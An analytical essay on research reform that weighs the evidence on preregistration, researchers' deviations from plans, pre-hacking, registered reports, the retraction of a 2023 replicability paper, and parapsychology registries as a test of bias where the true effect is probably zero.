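Many economists register a trial without writing a pre-analysis plan, so research in economics can separate the effect of registering from the effect of the plan itself. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) analysed 15,992 test statistics from randomised experiments. They looked for an excess of results just past the 5% threshold, which is a sign of p-hacking, rather than comparing success rates.

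According to Bastian's PLOS account of Brodeur's talk, registered and unregistered studies showed no difference in these signs, but studies with full analysis plans seemed to have less p-hacking. In a passage that Maziarz quotes, Brodeur and colleagues conclude that a detailed enough plan reduces a researcher's "wiggle room" once the data are in, and may also make selective reporting harder.

The vague plan above, with its 48 analyses, would lead us to expect this result. The result also suggests a reason for the null finding in psychology, because van den Akker and colleagues counted a study as registered whether its plan was detailed or sketchy. However, economists who write long plans may be more careful in general, and nobody randomly assigned them to write long plans. The result is therefore evidence for detailed plans, but it doesn't prove that they work.

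### How far researchers depart from their plans

In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 300 plans with the resulting articles. They found inconsistencies in six elements of the studies, including the definitions of variables, data collection, the statistical model and the rule for drawing conclusions. In the 2024 article on this work, they wrote that plans often lack detail and that undisclosed deviations are frequent. Vagueness also makes deviations hard to count. If a plan doesn't cover outliers, the article can't deviate from it on that point, so a vague plan can score better on consistency than a detailed one.

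Claesen and colleagues (2021) looked at the first 27 studies to earn a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science*. Only three had either followed the plan completely or disclosed every deviation, according to PLOS. Some deviations were trivial or debatable, but others were the kind that registration is supposed to expose. In 14 studies, the researchers reported analyses that were not in the plan, and they disclosed this in only 3. In 5 studies, they left out some of the registered analyses, and they disclosed or explained this in 2.

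Clayson and colleagues did a similar check on studies that use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG researchers have a lot of flexibility because they make many choices when they clean and analyse the recordings. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, the team found 385 preregistered studies and registered reports, 92 of which had led to published papers. They compared each paper with its plan on eight points, such as sample size, exclusion rules and statistical methods. Only 15 of the 92 papers (16%) matched the plan on every point, and on average 60% of the registered details matched.

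The 16% is low partly because a single small mismatch was enough to fail a paper. Clayson thought busy researchers do not bother to report small changes they believe will not affect the result, and he did not accuse anyone of misconduct. He also pointed out that nobody knows how much many of these changes matter. His own study was a registered report, and the published paper lists the team's deviations.

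The other 293 registrations are harder to interpret because some of the studies may still be running and others may have had null results. Emily Jones, a developmental neuroscientist who was not involved, suggested that researchers with a null result should add it to the registration, even if they never write a paper.

These rates resemble those of the undeclared changes that COMPare found in medical trials. The consequences differ because a switched primary outcome in a trial is plainly important, whereas psychology plans often contain several hypotheses of equal rank. Maziarz cites another study by van den Akker's group, in which about half of the registered psychology studies failed to report at least one planned hypothesis.

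Deviating from a registered plan is sometimes the right decision. During their matched comparison, Van den Akker and colleagues realised that their method for unregistered studies assumed that every hypothesis predicted an effect, so they dropped the registered group's hypotheses that predicted no effect. They disclosed the change and also reported the original analysis, which gave a practically identical result, so readers can easily judge the change for themselves.

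### The retraction of a paper on rigour

*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, November 2023) seemed to provide the missing evidence that such reforms work. It reported on 16 new effects that four laboratories had found in pilot studies and then tested again with large samples, registered plans and open materials. The replications succeeded 86% of the time. In the more recent and much larger project reported in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the success rate was 55% for claims from the older literature.

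Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, one of the founders of AsPredicted, were among the paper's co-authors. The center's *The reforms are working* presented the study as evidence that low replicability is not inevitable and that rigorous practices are associated with high replicability.

Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer raised two main objections. The first, stated in the abstract of *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), was that the study's observational design could not support the claim that rigorous methods caused the high rate. All four laboratories used the same practices, so there was no comparison group without them. Each laboratory also chose by its own criteria which pilot findings to submit, so the 16 effects may have been unusually solid from the start.

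The second objection was about the study plan. *Of course it's preregistered. Just give me a sec* (2023) quotes the paper's statement that all analyses were preregistered, both for the individual studies and for the project as a whole. Bak-Coleman and Devezer went through the project's public files and found no plan for the analyses behind the paper's title. In the published version of their critique, *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they wrote that the project originally set out to study the decline effect, not replicability. The decline effect is the idea that merely investigating an effect scientifically makes it weaker. Writers for the Amsterdam magazine Spiegeloog checked the files in March 2024 and found a plan for analysing the replications but none for the claim that rigorous methods had improved them.

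The gap mattered because a replication rate depends heavily on how success is measured, as the larger project later showed, and the authors had not registered the measure that produced their 86% rate.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), lists misstated hypotheses, preregistration that was claimed but missing, outcomes and analyses chosen with knowledge of the data, and incomplete reporting.

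The authors saw it differently. Before publication, they had told the journal that the project had always had two aims: to test for declining effects and to find out whether rigorous practices go with high replicability. They considered these practically the same question because they believed that poor research practices cause effects to decline. When no decline appeared, they moved most of the discussion of declining effects to the supplement. After the retraction, they posted a letter that contested at least some of the objections and presented the journal's invitation to submit a new paper as a chance to revise. One of the critics replied, in a comment under Jessica's *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, that the editors had only left open the possibility of submitting a different paper. The critic also rejected the idea that the episode had been an embarrassing mistake,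 arguing that the published paper had obscured the study's original purpose.

Jessica, a computer scientist who writes on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, had been a reviewer late in the investigation. She found that the paper was inconsistent about which effects counted as the original discoveries, and that only a handful of the pilot studies had registered plans, although it stated that all of them did. She also noted that two reviewers had complained before publication that information on the pilots was missing. In the comments, Gelman agreed with the criticisms but pointed out that many published papers have the same faults and journals almost never retract them.

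The authors' defence has some merit about the aims, since a project can have two. It does not justify the sentence about preregistration, which was false for the central analysis. The individual replications did have a public, registered plan, but readers took it to cover a claim it did not cover. Two critics discovered this by reading the public files, after 17 authors, several reviewers and the editors had let the sentence through. The journal then spent months on the case.

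### Whether it matters when a decision was made

Some critics doubt that it matters whether researchers choose an analysis before or after they see the data. Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue, in Maziarz's summary, that credibility depends on how well a theory explains the phenomenon, so researchers should work on better theories. Rubin (2020) argues that readers do not need to know when researchers made a decision if the researchers show their integrity in other ways. At the Royal Society workshop, Chris Donkin said that justifying an analysis with "I said it beforehand" instead of the size of a p-value just replaces one arbitrary reason with another.

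Bastian replied in PLOS that choosing an analysis by its p-value is the opposite of arbitrary, because it pushes the published results in one direction, which a choice made before the data exist cannot do.

The psychologist Daniël Lakens, one of the main defenders of preregistration, bases his case on the severity of a test. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would probably have failed it. Suppose two articles each report a p-value of 0.03, but one team ran a single registered analysis while the other ran ten and published the best. The second team's test was much easier to pass, but the published articles look the same. According to Maziarz, Lakens (2019) accepts that there are other ways to prevent bias. Lakens argues that registration lets other people judge how capable a test was of proving the prediction false.

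On this view, choosing an analysis after the data arrive is a problem only because the researcher may have chosen it for its result, and readers cannot tell. Choi (2024), also cited by Maziarz, makes a similar distinction among philosophical accounts of prediction. Accounts that value a prediction because it guarantees that the data did not shape the hypothesis favour preregistered research, even though researchers sometimes deviate from their plans.

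Szollosi and Rubin are therefore right about cases in which readers can rule out selection by other means. Readers can do so if the theory allows only one way to test it, if researchers report all 48 possible analyses and nearly all of them agree, or if researchers settle the analysis before unblinding the data. But few theories in psychology determine how to treat outliers, most articles report one analysis out of many, and even honest researchers can talk themselves into a convenient choice.

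Rubin (2025) argues more convincingly that registration only helps readers judge severity if researchers may not deviate from the plan. Once they may change an analysis after seeing the data, the 5% error rate no longer applies to the changed analysis. Lakens (2024) accepts some deviations, for example when an assumption behind the planned test turns out to be false, because they can make the conclusion more valid. Both can be right, since the new analysis may be better than the planned one and still be a less severe test. If researchers report both analyses side by side, as Nosek and colleagues advise, the planned one keeps its error rate.

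Critics also often say that preregistration discourages exploratory work, and supporters reply that a plan only separates the analyses a team predicted from those it came up with later. Moin Syed, who attended the workshop, listed the claim that registration prohibits exploration among several he considers false. Rubin and Donkin (2024) argue that an openly exploratory result can be more convincing than a confirmatory one, because researchers who are not trying to confirm a prediction are under less pressure to force a significant result. This is psychologically plausible, but running more tests still raises the chance of a false positive, so readers need to know how many tests the researchers ran.

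Supporters of registration concede that it may discourage some good analyses. At the same workshop, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers warned of "model myopia", in which researchers report only the statistical model they registered when they should show how much the answer depends on the choice of model. Other speakers worried that researchers might feel bound to a plan they no longer believe in. Researchers deviate from their plans so often that this cannot be very common, but nobody knows how many good analyses have gone undone as a result.

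Part of the dispute is over whether anyone holds the claims being criticized. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, which Devezer co-wrote, criticizes several general statements about preregistration. *The torture of straw men*, a reply by a leading reform advocate, accepts the criticisms but suggests that no one holds the claims as stated. The political scientist Kevin Munger objects that Lakens wants rules for all of social science but denies needing evidence that they improve it. The argument from severity doesn't need such evidence, because it follows from probability that the best of ten tests is easier to pass than a single test. But a rule that takes up every researcher's time does need it, and so far the evidence from psychology that preregistration improves planning is clearer than the evidence that it reduces p-hacking.

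### Choosing a favourable design before registering

Maziarz makes a different argument, which would apply even if every plan were perfect and every researcher followed it. He observes that researchers have a better chance of publishing in a good journal if their result differs from earlier ones, and that results often depend on small decisions about design and analysis. A researcher who knows the field can therefore guess which design will give a striking result and register that one. Maziarz calls this pre-hacking.

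He gives several examples. A researcher who expects extreme cases to show the largest effect can register a statistical method that gives those cases more weight. A sponsor can register a trial that admits only the patients most likely to benefit. A company can register a trial that compares a drug with obvious side effects, such as a dry mouth, to a sugar pill. Patients who notice the side effects can guess that they have the real drug, and their expectations may improve their results. The drug would probably look less effective against a placebo that also caused a dry mouth.

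Some of these examples are more troubling than others. In Maziarz's example of a selective trial, researchers tested the cancer drug trastuzumab on patients with a particular biomarker and found a large benefit. A later trial in patients without that marker found no significant benefit. Both results can be true, and the first is misleading only if someone applies it to all patients. The first trial's p-value is valid because the researchers collected new data and ran one analysis. The sugar pill is worse, since it may make the drug appear to have a benefit it lacks. Neither case involves p-hacking in the usual sense, and Maziarz acknowledges that his use of the term requires a broad definition.

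His argument is stronger for a whole field than for a single study. If 20 teams test a treatment that does nothing, one of them should find a significant effect by chance, even if all 20 follow perfect plans. If the teams also vary their designs to find something new, the results will differ by more than chance. A complete public registry would let readers count the 20 attempts, but it would not help much with the varied designs, because the studies would no longer be attempts at the same thing. Maziarz cites Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), who pooled 19 projects in the social sciences and found that differences in design changed the results about as much as differences in analysis, and considerably more than differences between the populations studied.

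He does not show how many researchers choose designs strategically. His evidence is that the incentives exist and that results are fragile, so pre-hacking is possible and probably worthwhile, but few researchers would admit to it and it would not be visible in a registry. The remedies he discusses include running many reasonable versions of a study or analysis side by side, and concentrating on treatments whose effects are large enough to survive such changes. A knowledgeable reader could also object to the sugar pill before the trial begins, but on a self-service site nobody is assigned to do this.

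## Registered reports: peer review before the data

An expert could have objected to the sugar pill before the trial began, but nobody asked one. For a registered report, the journal asks experts to review the study's plan and decides whether to publish the study before the researchers collect any data.

The neuroscience and psychology journal *Cortex* launched registered reports in 2013. A parapsychology journal had run a similar scheme from 1976 to 1992, but few people outside that field knew about it. By late 2021, more than 300 journals offered registered reports (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*). By 2023, researchers had completed over 600 of them (Baldwin, 2023, *Misaligned incentives in mental health research*), or roughly two per journal in ten years. Even at *Cortex*, they made up only about 10% of the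 research articles accepted from 2018 to 2022 (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025, *Practical routes to preregistration*). The Journal of Consumer Research (2026) offers the format but expects it to account for a very small proportion of its papers.

### The two stages

At Stage 1, authors submit an ordinary article with an analysis plan in place of the results. Reviewers judge whether the question is important and still open, and whether the method can answer it. At the Journal of Consumer Research, authors must also say what they will conclude from each possible result, including a null one.

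In the previous section's invented experiment, some students write down when and where they will study. A reviewer could object that time on the learning platform is a poor measure of studying and ask for a better one. Another could ask what a null result would mean. With 200 students per group, even an observed difference of zero would be compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. If a difference of that size matters, the experiment needs more students.

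Some journals set a minimum chance of detecting the effect. *Cortex* requires 90% at a significance threshold of 2%, whereas researchers more commonly aim for 80% at 5%. For the invented experiment, that would raise the sample from 200 to about 330 students per group. Binney and colleagues add that authors often plan for the smallest effect worth finding, because published estimates tend to be too high. Halving the target effect quadruples the required sample.

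Once the reviewers are satisfied, usually after revisions, the editor issues in-principle acceptance. The authors then run the study and write the Stage 2 manuscript, which keeps the original introduction and methods and adds the results and discussion. Reviewers check whether the authors followed the plan and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. They cannot recommend rejection on the grounds that the result is null or unwelcome. Authors cannot rewrite the introduction around whichever hypothesis worked, which rules out HARKing in its usual form.

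Journals can leave this process to Peer Community In Registered Reports (PCI RR), a non-profit platform that organises both rounds of review. Authors can then take the finished paper to one of several participating journals. *Royal Society Open Science* accepted *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* this way, without further outside review.

### Quality checks, changes and unplanned findings

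A null result can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment did not work. At Stage 1, authors therefore specify quality checks, which are conditions the data must meet for the test to count. Typical checks in *Registered report guidelines* are positive controls, where a known effect should appear if the method works, and the absence of floor or ceiling effects, where scores bunch at the bottom or top of the scale and leave no room for a difference. In the invented experiment, a check might require at least 90% of the planning group to write a plan.

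The checks on whether an experiment worked must not depend on whether the hypothesis is true. They must also be fixed before the results are known, because otherwise authors and reviewers can decide that an experiment failed just because they dislike its result.

Authors need the editor's approval to change the plan, and they can normally make only minor changes. Baldwin writes that when she could not get access to the dataset in her accepted plan, she explained the problem to the editor and wrote a new protocol for a similar dataset, which reviewers assessed and accepted. If they had refused, she could have withdrawn the report and published the study as an ordinary article. Researchers with only a registry entry can make the same change without approval.

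Authors can still report findings they did not plan, but they must label them as exploratory and cannot base the main conclusions on them. The Journal of Consumer Research allows only a few such findings and requires authors to report them briefly.

The rules leave some room for judgement. *Oscillatory and Aperiodic Contributions to EEG Event‐Related Time‐Frequency Metrics During Cognitive Control*, a registered report from 2025, lists three deviations from its plan. Two were harmless, since the sample sizes differed only slightly and the extra analysis was added to meet a reviewer's concern. The third is more questionable. The researchers had planned to compare high and low stakes in a gambling task, as well as wins and losses, but dropped the stakes comparison after a preliminary analysis showed only weak and sporadic differences. Dropping a planned comparison because it showed little is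 a form of selective reporting. It did little damage here because the researchers disclosed it and put the preliminary results in a supplement.

### The incentive that a registry entry leaves in place

A researcher who registers a plan and gets a null result still has to find a journal that will publish the result. That is a reason to abandon the study, emphasise a secondary result or deviate from the plan without saying so. Baldwin cites research on antidepressant trials in which 98% of the positive trials were published, but only 48% of the negative ones. Few if any journals require editors or reviewers to read the registered plan, according to Binney and colleagues, so an undisclosed deviation carries little risk.

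Once a journal has accepted a study in principle, a positive result no longer improves its chance of publication. The table compares the registered report with a registry entry and a published protocol (a study plan published as its own article). The two ratings come from Binney and colleagues.

| | Registry entry | Published protocol | Registered report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do outside experts review the plan? | No | Yes | Yes |
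| Who decides on changes? | The authors | The authors | The editor |
| Does a journal promise to publish the results? | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Control of bias by the authors | Low | Middling | High |
| Control of publication bias | Low | Low | High |

Some rewards for positive results remain. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, found that articles with more positive findings were cited more, among both registered reports and ordinary papers. Authors may also want their theory to be right.

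### More null results

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. In 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports, the results supported the first hypothesis that the paper tested.

The 96% support rate is implausible even without a comparison to registered reports, so the case against it doesn't depend on who chooses to write them. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 80% power would support only about 80% of them. To reach 96% without selecting for positive results, researchers would need to be right almost every time and run studies with at least 96% power. Yet when the Open Science Collaboration repeated significant psychology findings, only 36% were significant again.

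The 44% is harder to interpret. Authors who know that a journal will publish any result may test riskier hypotheses. Editors also want questions to which either answer would be informative, which excludes hypotheses that are almost certain to be true. If the studies had 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a success rate of 44% would mean that about 46% of the hypotheses were true, roughly what one would expect from researchers testing open questions. The 52-point gap therefore reflects both less selective reporting and different hypotheses, and Scheel and colleagues' comparison cannot separate the two effects.

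Many registered reports are replications, which often fail, but this cannot explain the whole gap. Suppose replications succeeded 36% of the time and the other registered reports 96% of the time, like ordinary papers. Replications would have to make up nearly nine-tenths of the 71 reports to bring the average down to 44%. If they made up 55%, as they did in Schäfer and Schwarz's sample of registered studies, the average would be 63%.

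O'Mahony used a closer comparison, matching each of 170 registered reports in psychology, health and related fields with two ordinary papers. The registered reports again supported fewer of their hypotheses. She also checked 12 papers of each kind for HARKing and found signs of it only in the ordinary ones, though the sample was very small. She left open whether the format caused these differences.

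Allen and Mehler (2019) counted null results in 127 registered reports. Baldwin gives their figure as 60%, while Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, give about 50%. Both figures are far above the 5% to 20% that Pick and colleagues quote for ordinary articles. It is well established that registered reports bring many more null results into print. How much they reduce p-hacking is still uncertain, although the case that they do is stronger than for preregistration alone, where van den Akker and colleagues' matched comparison found no difference.

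### Higher ratings for rigour

Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on 19 criteria, including rigour, importance, novelty and creativity. According to Baldwin, Soderberg's team had matched the two groups of papers by topic, author and journal. The registered reports scored higher on every criterion. The advantage was large for rigour and overall quality, but for novelty and creativity it was small and could have been due to chance.

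The raters' opinions of the format may have affected their scores, since they could often tell which papers were registered reports, partly because such papers tend to mention it. However, raters who had doubted that registered reports improve quality gave similar scores, so enthusiasm for the format is unlikely to account for the whole difference. The study's senior author was Brian Nosek, whose Center for Open Science promotes the format.

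Careful researchers may be more likely to choose registered reports, and matching by author partly controls for this. Researchers may also choose the format for their best-planned or best-funded projects, which matching by author cannot control for. The Center for Open Science's own announcement, *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), calls the study observational.

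The finding on rigour is more secure than the one on novelty, because it has an obvious mechanism (reviewers can correct a design before anyone uses it) and some independent support. In research that Baldwin cites, a team reran the analyses of 35 registered reports with open data and code and fully reproduced the published results for 57% of them, compared with 31% for ordinary articles. On novelty, raters who favoured the format could have hidden a small loss, though there is no sign of a large one.

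A randomised trial would settle more of this than further matched comparisons. Nosek (2022) proposed one to the US National Science Foundation in *Randomized Trial of Registered Reports*.

### Whether authors keep to a reviewed plan

Stage 2 reviewers have the approved plan, so authors should find it harder to deviate from it unnoticed, but there is little direct evidence on whether they do. Clayson found that few EEG papers fully matched their plans, but this finding covers registered reports and ordinary preregistrations together.

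Spitzer (2025) found that peer-reviewed plans were significantly more restrictive than unreviewed ones, meaning that they left researchers fewer choices. Plans written on a detailed template for quantitative psychology were also more restrictive than standard OSF preregistrations. Spitzer then compared 19 published articles with their plans and found undeclared deviations in 14. Some plans in the sample had not been reviewed, so this is not a rate for registered reports. It does suggest that a more restrictive plan doesn't by itself make authors declare their changes.

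### Delay, labour and sample size

Stage 1 review usually takes several months, during which the researchers cannot start the study. This is a serious problem for anyone on a short contract or near the end of a doctorate. PCI RR offers scheduled review to shorten the wait. Researchers submit a short outline, the platform books reviewers for a fixed date some weeks later, and the researchers write the full manuscript in the meantime.

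Authors recover some of the time at the end because they rarely have to try one journal after another. According to Baldwin, *Cortex* rejects about 10% of registered reports at Stage 1 and none at Stage 2, compared with about 90% of ordinary submissions. Part of this difference may come from the kind of authors who choose the format.

Reviewers have to read each study twice, and the Journal of Consumer Research expects them to examine the plan as closely as they would a finished paper. Some of this work replaces reviews that would have happened anyway, because authors send rejected papers to other journals, which need reviewers too. Nobody in this literature seems to have measured whether the total amount of reviewing goes up or down. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) lists the extra effort for researchers and the small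 number of journals that accept registered reports among the format's drawbacks.

The format is hardest to use when participants are rare. Nearly half of the ordinary articles that *Cortex* accepted in 2022 involved people with a neuropsychological condition, but only one of the 62 registered reports from 2018 to 2022 did. Binney and colleagues blame conflicting demands from journal reviewers and ethics committees. A journal may want a larger sample than an ethics committee will allow, because taking part is a burden for each patient, and any change that the journal's reviewers request may require a new ethics approval.

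PCI RR tries to accommodate such studies by grading how much the authors already know about the data. At level 6, the strictest, no data exist yet. At level 3 the authors may have the data but have not looked at them, and at level 1 they have seen the key variables but have not run any planned analysis. Researchers at the lower levels must take precautions, such as using a much stricter significance threshold. They can begin collecting data during the review, but reviewers then have less chance to improve the design. Editors and reviewers still decide without knowing the results.

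### Fifty experiments out of 193

Reviewers can approve a plan that turns out not to work. The most detailed record of this comes from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020. Errington and colleagues set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers and completed 50, although the journal *eLife* had reviewed each protocol before laboratory work began.

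| Point reached | Experiments | Original papers |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for replication | 193 | 53 |
| Submitted to *eLife* as registered reports | 97 | 32 |
| Accepted | 87 | 29 |
| Started in the laboratory | 76 | 29 |
| Completed | 50 | 23 |

Half of the experiments dropped out before any reviewer saw a protocol, so peer review was not the main obstacle. None of the original papers described an experiment fully enough for the team to repeat it without asking the authors for details. For 32% of the experiments, the authors did not reply or were no help, and for 68% the team obtained no original data. Some laboratories would not share essential materials, and one agreement to transfer a piece of DNA was still unsigned after more than a year. Costs rose, and the team abandoned some workable experiments so that it could finish others. *eLife* rejected only two of the 32 reports, and the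 team gave up on a third after considering what the requested revisions would cost.

The team then ran into problems that reviewers had not foreseen. Of the 76 experiments the team started, 51 (67%) needed changes to the approved protocol. The team could make all the necessary changes in 21 of these, some in 18 and none in 12.

In one experiment on brain tumours, the plan required at least 80% of the cells to express a particular gene before the team implanted them. The cells never reached that level, even with new materials and the original authors' suggestions, and the team stopped. The quality check prevented an experiment on unsuitable cells, which might have produced a meaningless null result, but the original claim remained untested. In another experiment, the team could not detect the light signal meant to show tumour growth in mice. It selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to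 find the right timing and repeated the experiment. Its published paper includes the failed attempt, the pilot and the final version.

Completed replications took an average of 197 weeks from selection of the paper to final acceptance. Stage 1 review took 19 of those weeks, the laboratory work 90, and Stage 2 review 22. Each experiment cost about $53,000. Most of this time and money would have been needed even without registered reports, because someone would still have had to reconstruct the methods and get them to work.

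The completed experiments tested 136 effects that the original papers had reported as positive. According to Ellis (2022), in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 43% of the replications were significant in the same direction, and the median effect was 85% smaller than the original. Journals have often been reluctant to publish results like these. *eLife* accepted 17 of the team's 18 replication studies and rejected one, which the team posted as a preprint, so in-principle acceptance was a strong but not absolute promise.

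One of the 17 shows how differently reviewers can judge a design once they know the result. The team was testing whether a type of cancer drug works on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, and could not get all of the original cell lines, so it used some substitutes. At Stage 1 the reviewers knew about the substitutes and raised no concerns. When the replication found no significant effect, they suggested that the different cells might be the reason. They also questioned the timing of one experiment, although it matched the original study, and asked the team to call the result "inconclusive". The team refused, but discussed the reviewers' explanations as possibilities to test further, and *eLife* published the paper.

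## Parapsychology: registration where the true effect is probably zero

The comparisons in psychology are all limited because nobody knows how many of the hypotheses were true, and therefore how many positive results an unbiased literature would contain.

Parapsychology studies alleged psychic abilities such as extrasensory perception (ESP), which is knowledge gained without the ordinary senses, and psychokinesis (PK), which is influence over objects or living things by thought alone. Most scientists doubt that either exists. If they are right, every hypothesis in the field is false, and well-run tests should give a significant result about 5% of the time. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) calls such an area a "null field" and argues that any excess over chance in its findings is purely a measure of bias. The forum post *Parapsychology: the control group for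 science* compares the field to a placebo group, because it shows how many positive results researchers get when there is nothing to find, just as a placebo group shows how many patients improve without the drug.

The 5% chance rate is approximate. It applies to one-sided tests, and to two-sided tests if a significant result in either direction counts. If only results in the predicted direction of a two-sided test count, the chance rate is 2.5% and the excess is slightly larger.

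Homeopathy is another field where the true effect is probably zero, because most of its remedies are so diluted that they contain no active ingredient. *Homeopathy can offer empirical insights on treatment effects in a null field* (Sigurdson, Sainani and Ioannidis, 2023) examined 50 randomised, placebo-controlled trials from highly cited meta-analyses. Chance would make two or three of them significant, but 19 were, and 17 of those favoured homeopathy. Erdfelder and colleagues replied that selective publication alone could explain the apparent effect, according to the University of Marburg's *New publication about null effects* (2024). That would require many unpublished trials, since 19 significant results are 5% of 380. Only two of the 50 trials had a preregistered plan, so they cannot show what registration changes. Parapsychology allows that comparison, because its researchers have published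 registered and unregistered studies side by side in two separate periods.

### A journal that accepted papers before the results

In 1974 Martin Johnson, professor of parapsychology at Utrecht, proposed that researchers write the whole manuscript except the results, and start the experiment only once an editor had promised to publish it. He and his colleague Sybo Schouten then launched the *European Journal of Parapsychology*. In their 1976 policy, they asked authors to submit the rationale, the hypotheses, the number of participants and the statistical methods in advance. The editors wanted to print null results without turning the journal into "a graveyard for all 'unsuccessful' studies", so they judged the design instead of the outcome.

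The scheme had one round of review, without the second check that modern registered reports go through. As far as anyone knows, the journal did not keep the original submissions, so nobody can tell how closely authors followed them.

The journal also printed unregistered papers, and *Registered reports: an early example and analysis* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) compared the two kinds. It covered every experimental paper on psychic ability that the journal published between its first registered paper in 1976 and its last in 1992–93. A research assistant removed each front page, where a footnote showed whether the paper was registered, and shuffled the papers. Two of the authors then counted the hypotheses and the significant results without knowing which papers were registered.

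Of the 131 hypotheses tested in the 25 registered papers, 11 (8.4%) yielded significant results, compared with 66 of 232 (28.4%) in the 35 other papers. The gap remained in a model that accounted for experiments that tested several hypotheses. Neither the topic (ESP or PK) nor the date of publication explained it.

### A registry whose staff read the plans

The University of Edinburgh's Koestler Parapsychology Unit opened a study registry in 2012. Caroline Watt, a psychologist there, set it up with Jim Kennedy, who had worked in regulated medical research. *Lessons from the first two years of operating a study registry* (Watt and Kennedy, 2015) describes how it works.

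Researchers who register a study with the Koestler Parapsychology Unit label each hypothesis confirmatory or exploratory. One researcher studying whether vegans, vegetarians and omnivores differ in psychic ability labelled the study exploratory because nobody had tested the idea before and the sample would be too small for a firm answer. For a confirmatory study, the researcher must also fix in advance every analysis decision that could affect the result, including the rules for excluding data.

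Staff then check the plan, and they found something missing or unclear in virtually every first submission. Many researchers had not said whether a test was one-sided or two-sided. One planned to compare groups of participants based on their questionnaire scores but did not give the cut-offs, and so could have tried several after seeing the data and kept the one that gave the best result. The researcher supplied the cut-offs when the reviewers asked for them.

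Once staff accept a plan, they post it publicly, and the researcher cannot change, hide or withdraw it after testing begins. Watt and Kennedy point out that on the Open Science Framework, by contrast, a researcher can register several studies privately, see the results, and then make public only the registrations of those that worked.

The review covers only completeness and consistency. Unlike the editors in Utrecht, who judged designs, staff do not judge whether the hypothesis is sensible, whether another statistical method would be better, or whether the procedure rules out ordinary explanations for a positive result.

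Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, compared the registry's confirmatory studies with unregistered studies that the same nine journals had published since 2012. They found support for 16 of 100 registered hypotheses and for 95 of 204 unregistered ones (46.6%).

### How far each rate lies above chance

| Group | Hypotheses | Significant | Expected by chance | Percentage points above 5% |
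|---|---|---|---|---|
| *European Journal of Parapsychology*, registered | 131 | 11 (8.4%) | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| *European Journal of Parapsychology*, other | 232 | 66 (28.4%) | 11.6 | 23.4 |
| Koestler registry | 100 | 16 (16.0%) | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| Unregistered studies in the same journals | 204 | 95 (46.6%) | 10.2 | 41.6 |

In the older journal, the excess over chance was about a seventh as large in registered papers as in the others. In the recent comparison it was about a quarter as large.

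The 8.4% may be due to chance, which would produce 11 or more significant results about 6% of the time if the 131 tests were independent. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 16%, which has a 95% confidence interval of 9.4% to 24.7%. That interval is too narrow because several hypotheses often came from one experiment, but counting by experiment leads to the same conclusion. Of the 42 registered experiments, 14 supported at least one hypothesis. A hundred tests of an effect that does not exist would give five false positives on average, so the average number of experiments with a false positive would be at most five.

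Two objections to comparing registered and unregistered studies in ordinary psychology also do not apply in a field with no true effects. Researchers who register may choose riskier hypotheses, but here every hypothesis is equally false. They may also run larger studies, but a larger sample does not raise the false positive rate if the experiment is sound.

### What the remaining excess could be

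Unreported studies explain part of why the success rate is above 5%. The Koestler registry held 53 confirmatory studies, and 38 had posted results. Of the other 15, eight had yet to report, five had been discontinued, and Wiseman and Watt do not account for two. If these 15 had tested as many hypotheses per study as the rest, they would add about 39 hypotheses. Even if all 39 had failed, the success rate would be 11.5%. Bringing it down to 5% would take 220 missing null results, far more than the estimated 39.

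The same arithmetic suggests that unpublished studies cannot fully explain the unregistered literature's 95 significant results either. Those would be 5% of 1,900 tests, so researchers would have had to leave about 1,700 null results unpublished, eight times as many tests as they published. That seems unlikely in such a small field, so selective analysis or faulty experiments probably produced many of the significant results.

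A researcher can also preregister a faulty experiment in full detail, follow the plan exactly, and still get a false positive. Suppose a participant guesses which of four pictures a computer has picked, so that chance gives 25% correct. A programming error makes the computer pick the first picture 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. People also tend to choose the first picture, say in the same proportions. They will then be right 28% of the time without any psychic ability. A one-sided test would be significant about one time in six with 100 guesses, and about two times in three with 1,000.

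The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues in *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) that a larger sample strengthens the signal from a flawed experiment, a replication reproduces that signal, and preregistration only keeps the study from getting worse than it was when first conceived. Sensory leakage, where participants pick up the answer by ordinary means such as overhearing a remark, is one flaw that can persist through all three.

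This suggests a version of Maziarz's pre-hacking that is specific to fields where the true effect is probably zero. A researcher who runs pilot studies and registers the most successful design gains nothing if the pilots succeeded by luck, because luck won't carry over to the registered study. But if a pilot succeeded because of a flaw in its design, the registered study will have the same flaw.

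Researchers may also have departed from their plans without saying so, as many do in medicine and psychology, but Wiseman and Watt did not check for this. Fraud is also possible, and Watt and Kennedy say that registration does not prevent it.

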